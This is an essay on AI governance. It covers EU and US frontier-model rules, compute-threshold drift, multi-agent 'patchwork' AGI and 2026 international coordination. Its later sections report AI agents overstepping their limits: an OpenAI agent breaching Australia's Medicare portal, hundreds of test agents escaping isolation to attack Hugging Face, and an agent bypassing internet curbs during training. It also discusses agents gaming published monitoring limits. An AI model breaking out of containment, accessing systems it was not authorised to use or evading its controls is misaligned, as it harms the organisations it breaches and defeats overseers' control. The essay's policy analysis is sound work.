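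The stricter duties include testing the model, partly by attacking it, and reducing the risks that the tests reveal. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

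Howell's complaint that the EU deals almost entirely with particular products and uses is therefore only partly fair. It describes the Act's older chapters well but leaves out this one.

### The EU's rules for uses

The Act's older chapters list *high-risk* uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, health insurance pricing, education, policing and border control. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Legal 500 reports that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gave more time without fixing this.

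Where a sector already has a strong regulator, the Act often leaves the details to it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the full high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, while cars, aircraft and trains mostly stay under their own laws, which can add requirements for AI. The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

One advantage of rules for particular uses is that the regulator often doesn't need to know how a product was made. A drug has to pass clinical trials whether a chemist or an AI model designed it, so drug regulators don't need a definition of AGI to enforce that requirement.

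### Frontier laws in American states

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for *frontier developers* resemble the EU's rules for models much more than its rules for uses. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies have to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

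### One model under both kinds of rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells access to it in Europe. A software company in Lyon adapts the model to rank job applicants, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network.

The Lyon company's tool turns out to mark down people with gaps in their careers, which hurts mothers most. The developer's safety tests would probably never find this, because the fault comes from the Lyon company's instructions. The high-risk rules are much better suited to this kind of fault. From December 2027, the company will have to manage the tool's risks, keep records and let people oversee its decisions.

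Rules on particular uses do little to stop a criminal who uses AI to hack. Hacking is already illegal, but he won't register his use of AI with anyone, and the police usually get involved after the damage is done. Only the developer could have tested beforehand whether the model was good at finding security holes and made it refuse requests to find them.

| Case | EU rules for models | EU rules for uses |
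|---|---|---|
| The Lyon tool marks down career gaps | Probably miss it | Cover it from December 2027 |
| A criminal hacks a hospital with the model | Require tests and safeguards beforehand | Miss it |
| A much simpler program ranks applicants just as unfairly | Don't apply | Cover it |
| A small, efficient model is just as good at hacking | Light duties, unless the Commission designates it | Miss it |
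| A developer uses its next model only for its own research | Probably don't apply | Don't apply |

The last row shows a serious gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But models speed up AI research inside the labs, often before their public release. California partly fills this gap by requiring companies above its threshold to report on internal use.

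The interaction between the two sets of rules also creates a problem. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If Lyon starts selling its tool in November 2027 and the developer replaces the underlying model a year later, the tool could rank people quite differently even if Lyon hasn't touched its own code. It is unclear whether that counts as a significant change in the tool's design.

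### How a compute threshold drifts

Lawmakers set thresholds by training compute because a company knows that figure early, before anyone knows what the model can do. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to the Act's reasoning that training takes so much planning that developers should know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute.

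If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, what took 10²⁵ operations at the start takes

10²⁵ ÷ *r*^*t*

after *t* years.

| Years later | *r* = 1.8 | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations will take less than the Commission's threshold of 10²³ after about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will happen after only 2.6 years. Even the Act's light duties might then not apply to such a model, although it could do everything the drafters worried about.

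Estimates of *r* vary a lot. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes *r* about 2.8. Its plausible range of 5 to 14 months puts *r* between 1.8 and 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that *r* was about 4. Cunningham and colleagues assume roughly 3. The estimates differ partly because people measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which leaves out most of the gains from later training.

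Comparing two real models gives a similar answer. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text the model learns from. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, are around 2 × 10²⁵. The computation used therefore fell sixfold between the two models, or a little under threefold a year. DeepSeek-V3 was better on most tests, so the computation needed for equal ability probably fell faster.

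A model's ability also depends on more than its training compute. It can often solve harder problems if it spends longer on each one or has better tools, and neither increases its training compute.

### Should the line move up or down?

If the law's purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, all this is a reason to lower the threshold each year. But the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the purpose as covering the most advanced models at a given time. Companies keep using more compute, so on that view the threshold should rise, or it will apply to many models no longer near the frontier. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

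These models may trail the leaders and still be harmful. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 is about as able as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶ in 2023. Raising the threshold makes sense only if society has become better at coping with such models since then. The Commission mentions society's adaptation as a reason the list of systemic models might change. For hacking, assessing adaptation would mean checking whether hospitals have fixed their networks, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

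The most obvious response to drift is to update the threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to do this "when necessary". The Commission had planned to brief EU governments on an update in September 2025, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, although work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). By April, experts and governments had urged an update, but Bertuzzi found no commitment to one. The July 2026 text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

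An automatic formula would avoid this delay, but someone would have to choose how fast the threshold falls. After three years, a threshold that falls sixfold a year would be one-eighth of one that falls threefold a year.

Another reply is to test abilities directly, which the Act already allows because compute only creates a presumption. But testing every general-purpose model would be slow. If each evaluation takes one to two weeks, as METR's do at minimum, a single team would need between four and thirteen years to test the 201 to 327 models that Epoch AI counted. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to test first, and the Commission can use its designation power to cover efficient models if it notices them.

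California puts the main duties on large developers. These duties are harder to avoid by training a slightly smaller model, because a company that has crossed the threshold once has to manage risks across its work. This approach also spares universities and start-ups. But because the duties depend on the developer's size and not just on compute, a small company with a very efficient method, or a foreign one that publishes its weights and earns little, could have a dangerous model and almost no duties.

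### General ability as many services

All of these laws assume that there is a general model to regulate. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general ability would come in that form. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that it would come as a growing collection of *services*, such as translating, designing and writing code, with no need for a single machine that did everything. His reasoning starts with AI research itself:

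1. Progress in AI makes it possible to automate human tasks bit by bit.
2. AI research consists of human tasks.
3. AI research can therefore be automated bit by bit too, and this includes the work of developing new AI services.

On this view, a world that can quickly produce a service for any task already has general intelligence, even if each service does only one thing. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he wrote that "comprehensive" has the same role in the framework's name as "general" has in AGI.

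Drexler separates developing a system from using it. A translation service might draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Its task doesn't require it to rewrite itself or make long-term plans. Its developers can test it thoroughly before release because it stays the same afterwards. He thought basic research could go fast with little human guidance, while systems that act in the world needed careful management.

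If he is right, rules for particular uses could handle most of the regulation needed. A regulator would check each service, such as translation or design, against the rules for its own task. He still saw dangers in a world of such services, including ones that help criminals, become addictive, or make it easier to build the risky, self-changing agents he considered unnecessary.

Events have only partly matched this picture. The leading companies now sell single models that translate, design and write code. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models were very different from anything he had expected. His assessment is understandable, since developers still train a model first and then release a mostly fixed version. But a shared model connects services that he could treat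 as separate.

His claim that nobody would gain much from an open-ended agent also looks doubtful. Someone who wants to be rich has an obvious use for an agent that will earn money by whatever means work. Mollick made a small request of this kind when he asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a business and let it choose which one.

### General ability from a network

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, begin from a similar picture and reach a very different conclusion about oversight. The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, cite Drexler as a forerunner. They argue that AGI might first appear as a *patchwork*, a network of agents that are each well short of AGI:

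1. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents.
2. These agents have different skills and tools, and shared technical standards let them find one another and hand over work.
3. A network can then complete tasks that none of its members could do alone.
4. If those tasks cover enough fields, the network as a whole has general intelligence.

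In their example, a network of agents produces a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to find trends, and the first puts everything together. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs the agents assign them.

A rule applied to one model at a time can miss such a network. Imagine 40 specialised models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Each is at half the EU's threshold, but together their training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice California's threshold. Both laws apply their thresholds to each model separately. The network could also become much more capable overnight if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks, even if nobody had trained a new model.

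The abilities of several models don't add up the way their operations do, just as forty average chess players don't make a grandmaster. Errors also accumulate when agents pass work along. If each of ten handovers goes right 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. If the agents catch and fix four out of five mistakes, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Whether a patchwork could match a strong single model therefore depends heavily on how well its members check one another. Tomašev and colleagues offer a hypothesis about this but no experimental test. They also expect a patchwork to take longer to develop if businesses find agents expensive to set up and connect.

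Drexler's picture seems to favour piecemeal rules, since a regulator could deal with each service separately. But Tomašev and colleagues show that building AI piece by piece can make overseeing the whole more important. If the dangerous ability exists only in the connections between agents, forty regulators could each inspect one agent and correctly find nothing wrong with it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on the same hypothesis and describes this as a gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the system.

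Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market in which agents trade. The market would be partly closed, each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and automatic brakes would slow activity if it surged. An agent might have to put down a deposit before taking on a risky job and lose the deposit if it behaved badly. The second is minimum safety standards for each agent.

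The third layer is monitoring. Overseers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents could complete and look for stable clusters of agents that exchanged a lot of information. They would keep some of the measures that trigger an intervention secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a published limit. The fourth layer is outside institutions, such as insurers, courts and international agreements. Courts could treat a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a whole for what its staff do together.

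They also suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages between agents are visible from outside while a model's internal reasoning is hard to read. That would be true in a market designed for the purpose, but agents already working on the open internet can exchange messages anywhere, and their owners would need a reason to move them into such a market. Safety checks take time and money, so certified agents could lose business to uncertified ones unless customers paid extra for certification.

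This supports joint analysis much more than it supports a single authority. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent overseers, and they mention licensed private auditors who would compete to check compliance. They admit that a directory of identities and a way to halt the market need some central control. Powerful people or the network itself might take over that control.

### Is AGI a useful category at all?

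Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the category for a different reason. They think aiming for AGI makes AI research worse, and they describe six "traps". One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they share a goal. OpenAI, for example, publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But press reports from December 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under the second definition, higher sales could bring AGI closer without any change in the technology.

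Another trap is "generality debt", or relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings of generality, including handling many kinds of task and many kinds of data. A developer who promises a system for everything never has to state the normal conditions under which it should work, so nobody can test it properly.

The AI Act avoids the term AGI, but it refers to models with "significant generality" without saying how general a model must be. The Commission later answered with a threshold for the number of operations used in training. Other proposals would depend even more on a definition of AGI. Some Delphi respondents wanted separate rules for AGI and narrow AI, and many of their proposals would require a distinction between the two that courts could apply.

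Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals at once instead of AGI, and to let more people and disciplines help choose those goals. The natural equivalent for a lawmaker is to write rules for particular uses, such as hiring, diagnosis or hacking. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that better definitions of AGI would avoid the traps they describe, but they still think the word attracts too much hype for a careful definition to help enough.

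Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are arguing about what researchers should aim for, though, and the law can properly regulate work toward a bad goal. Companies are building general models whether or not anyone else approves. A government could agree with the whole paper and still want to know what those models can do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that some collective problems may require a strong consensus on one goal, and give the climate crisis as an example.

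### The case for treating general models separately

Some researchers think general models need their own law, for reasons that don't depend on whether those models are called AGI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives three: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is available, and a model can spread quickly to many users. These problems come from the model and its release, so a hospital or bank regulator can do very little about them.

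The structure of the industry supports rules on general capability, since only the developer can repair a shared model. A rule that applied only to uses would require the Lyon company and a hundred other customers to find a fault in a model they can't inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would still put most safeguards close to where harm happens, and the case of the career gaps shows why some have to be there.

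Vague boundaries aren't a decisive objection either, because a law can work with an imprecise category if most cases are clear and someone has the authority to decide the rest. Courts apply laws to "medicines" and "vehicles" every day, although people argue about vitamin pills and electric scooters. The leading frontier models are clearly general under almost any of the eight meanings. The hard cases are smaller models near a threshold. Misclassifying them usually matters less, though an efficient model that is very good at hacking would be an exception.

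The patchwork hypothesis is harder to answer, because it holds that every model could pass. But Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of a single base model. If so, the base model's developer can make every copy refuse certain tasks. If the copies run on the developer's own computers, the developer could also notice thousands of them working on the same problem, which none of its customers could see. It couldn't see this if people had downloaded the model, or if the agents came from forty different companies.

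## How has the existing patchwork handled rising capabilities?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI searched its records of billions of test and training runs and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June. Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed. With no central authority for AI, companies, website owners, national agencies and a few loose international groups had to deal with agents that could now do such things without being asked. Their record in 2026 is the best test so far of how piecemeal governance copes with rapidly rising capabilities.

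### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This happened on 18 June in California, which was before dawn on 19 June in Canberra, so accounts give both dates.

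The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

Only OpenAI and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have stopped the agent at that point. OpenAI could have cut it off and Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, but neither knew what was happening. Australia had no AI safety regulator, and its AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier that year, heard about the breach only three months later.

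By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, but the company had no clear duty to tell anyone else. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying anyone was at their discretion. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but not to foreign governments such as Australia's. In early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company didn't formally tell the Australian government about the breach until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

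On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. The agency could have acted at once, but its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency, which asked OpenAI for details and helped arrange a call with its security team for the following week. A briefing for the responsible minister described the breach as low impact and without regulatory implications. The description of the regulatory implications was probably accurate, because there was hardly any regulation that the breach could affect.

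The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September, nine days after the email. Nobody seems to have had a duty to tell the institute. An aide to the minister suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised."

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 23 September, during a visit to New York. OpenAI wasn't responsible for all of that last delay. The head of information security at Services Australia had planned to ask the company not to publish anything about it without the government's agreement.

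On 6 October, a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The committee could attract publicity but couldn't fine the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

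The federal police could have investigated but didn't, because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law. That may be right, but the question isn't settled, because the police never investigated.

### Where the 88 days went

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and Services Australia took about five to respond.

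A law requiring companies to report within two days of finding a breach would therefore have shortened the delay by about 27 days. Finding the breach on the day it happened would have shortened it by twice as much. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during training, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). This voluntary change probably helps more than a reporting deadline would, but OpenAI could drop it once people stop paying attention.

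Even responding in five days, as the government did, could be too slow next time. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a software weakness and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Services Australia took about 135 hours to switch off the portal after receiving the email.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case, though it hasn't published the full review. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from doing harm. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

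Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties. This seems wise, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking for it. If the law punished companies for every breach they reported, their safest policy might be not to look for breaches.

### Hugging Face and the pauses

OpenAI began its search because of a more serious incident in July, when agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that the UN's new scientific panel also published an account of the incident in September.

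This time the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and disclosed it on 16 July. By 20 July OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. That took about a week, compared with up to 54 days for Medicare. Part of the difference is that Hugging Face is a technology company and the Medicare portal was an old system that few people were watching.

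Several pauses followed:

- On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
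- On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
- Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

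These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of Dasdan's argument that competition overrides restraint. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead at full speed, yet two other leading companies stopped valuable work. But Dasdan said it would take a verifiable twelve-month pause to prove him wrong, and the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume.

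The European Commission had the strongest legal powers over frontier models but could not use them until August, after both breaches, so there is little enforcement to judge. In cash's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the EU and the United States could already hold the leading companies to account by consistently enforcing their existing AI and computer-crime laws, while a worldwide treaty would take years.

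He is probably right that enforcement would be quicker than a treaty. But it might not have covered the Medicare case, because the agent ran on an unreleased model, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly exclude models that a company uses only for its own research.

### Attempts to join the pieces

Governments and companies made at least seven attempts in 2026 to coordinate these separate efforts.

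| Attempt | Members | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (July) | Experts on the panel, governments and others in the Dialogue | The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue discusses it | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July) | 29 founding countries | General aims of cooperation and safety | None announced |
| Finnish and Norwegian call (September) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None, but it asks for testing, incident reports and work on an agency | None |
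| US-China dialogue (September) | Two governments | A channel for AI incidents, and more talks | None announced |
| White House accord (September) | The US president and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine countries and nine companies at the signing | Disclose risks, be able to shut models down, publish test results | Left to national authorities |
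| Bridgetown call (November) | The UN and Barbados as hosts, with other countries' support unclear | Begin discussing a framework | None |

The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). At the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would provide the evidence and the Dialogue had to provide direction.

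The Dialogue brought in new countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. But UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'* dates the next meeting to May 2027, ten months after the first, and models could change a great deal in between.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization will be a permanent body headquartered in Shanghai, with founders including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes its aim as developing AI in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. Neither account mentions inspections, penalties or duties for companies, so it is not yet clear what the organisation would do about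 an agent that broke into a foreign website.

On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring countries together when AI crosses certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

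Reports differ on how many countries signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories. Two are Finns and one is the president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same number. Kazakhstan signed both this call and the agreement on the Shanghai organisation, so the two groups overlap.

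Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call for oversight isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign it at the launch. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of the countries that didn't sign might prefer to lead their own initiative. Britain wanted to work on standards through the G20, which it chairs in 2027, and France soon had its own declaration.

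The most detailed promises are in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Developers committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment would cover an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

The declaration is much weaker on reporting, which is what went wrong in Australia. The signatories recognised the value of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, but they set no deadline and didn't decide who should be told. They promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate".

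Uneven membership is another weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, but of them, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris on 9 November. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said the Paris text had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before selling in a market. That could make a voluntary declaration nearly binding without a new international agency, if the countries enforcing it had markets too valuable for companies to give up.

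On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The Bridgetown summit's own call only asked them to "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold countries to his deadline. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI.

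WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General wanted countries to use common terms and comparable tests, and to share what they learned from serious incidents. He wasn't asking for one set of rules for everybody. His proposal is close to a system where analysis is done jointly but regulation is left to many separate regulators.

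Many countries would struggle to take part even in that. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said rich countries had about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries had six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build such capacity, starting with about $3 billion, but no donors were named at the summit. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing power.

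Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI companies to pay if their agents hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted governments to be able to switch off the AI systems they buy. A government could require an off switch in its contract without a treaty, but Barbados alone is a small customer for a large AI company. A group of countries that all insisted on the same clause would have a much better chance of getting it. The clause wouldn't have helped Australia when an agent broke into Medicare, because the government hadn't bought that agent.

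Some countries also work together in pairs. On 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). This is a modest step, but two testing bodies can start comparing results without waiting for many governments to agree.

### What Washington has signed

In February 2026, the United States said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." That month it still joined China and 84 other countries in a declaration in Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. Dawn reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate.

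The position had softened only slightly by September, when the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But two days later, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the six companies signed the White House accord, which The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation.

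Washington has accepted broad statements, a direct arrangement with its main rival and promises from its own companies, but not an international body that could tell those companies what to do. It wasn't among the countries that signed in Paris on 9 November, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of an American or Chinese commitment at Bridgetown.

The arrangement with China could still matter more than several of the larger declarations because it includes the two countries with the strongest AI industries. If an agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials might use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. That would be valuable even if the two governments never agreed on a safety standard. But officials can't explain an incident that the company hasn't reported to them, so the channel depends on the kind of reporting that failed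 in the Medicare case.

American companies have gone somewhat further than their government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all signed in Paris. At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, along with common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents. The US government might accept a narrow ban more readily than a general AI agency, though the ban would still need some way to check compliance.

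### What worked

Separate organisations found, reported and stopped some dangerous behaviour. The first Australian health agency kept the agent out of its non-public data. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and disclosed it, which led OpenAI to search its records and find the Medicare breach. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records and said it found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

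Supporters of polycentric governance expect a system with many centres to work roughly this way. One organisation's discovery gave the others a reason to search, so no agency had to order every company to do it.

Governments also did some copying from each other. New York amended its frontier law to be close to California's. Australia now plans a duty to report incidents, which California and the EU already had. It is hard to know how much of this was copying and how much was several governments learning the same obvious lesson, but neither required a world agency.

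Outsiders also found problems that governments had missed. In October, international researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, and Australian officials took several government websites offline and urgently patched them.

### What fell between the pieces

The chain of discoveries depended partly on luck. If OpenAI's agents had entered only old government portals that nobody was watching, the company might have had no reason to start such a large search.

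Most of the duties were also voluntary or came too late. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had been trying to work out a standard for its own "voluntary actions". In September, the company was setting itself deadlines of six business days for disclosing incidents that were ready and twelve for those that needed a little more investigation. These deadlines are fairly strict, but OpenAI can change them.

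Nobody outside the companies clearly saw the whole problem. OpenAI contacted more than 100 organisations, and each learned about its own case. One small breach may look like a local computer problem, as it did at first to Services Australia, but a hundred suggest a problem with how a company trains its agents. OpenAI could see that pattern in its own records but not in Anthropic's or Google's. The UN panel could study incidents after they became public, but it did not regularly receive confidential reports from every developer.

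This is a strong argument for collecting reports in one place, but a much weaker one for putting the same office in charge of AI. An office that received every report could warn Australia, Barbados and Hugging Face that they faced the same problem, and let each decide what to do.

### Would a central authority have done better?

A central authority might have found the Medicare breach sooner, but only if it had been watching OpenAI's training runs. Otherwise it would have had to wait for OpenAI's search, and OpenAI didn't know about the breach until August. A duty to report could then have saved about four weeks, but an Australian law could have done the same if OpenAI had obeyed it.

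A shared international reporting rule would be more useful when incidents cross many borders. If each country where OpenAI notified someone had its own form and deadline, the company's staff could spend days working out whom to tell. A single rule would solve that, and it might help countries too small to pressure OpenAI alone. The body that ran it wouldn't also have to license models or shut down data centres.

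The fairest comparison is between the patchwork and a global agency that could have existed in 2026. Without American support, such an agency would have had little power over a company in San Francisco, and the American government openly opposed global governance. An agency with good inspectors and full access to every lab was as hypothetical as a patchwork in which every country had good reporting laws.

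We can observe only a world without a central authority, but even if we could also observe one with it, a year would be too short to tell reliably whether the authority reduced serious incidents. Suppose it would cut them from an average of four a year to two, and that incidents occur independently. In a one-year comparison, the world with the authority would still have at least as many incidents as the other about 27% of the time, just by chance.

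The incidents of 2026 were also fairly mild. They are useful evidence of how companies and governments deal with repairable mistakes, but much poorer evidence of how they would deal with an irreversible catastrophe. The case for a central power to stop a model is strongest for that kind of catastrophe.

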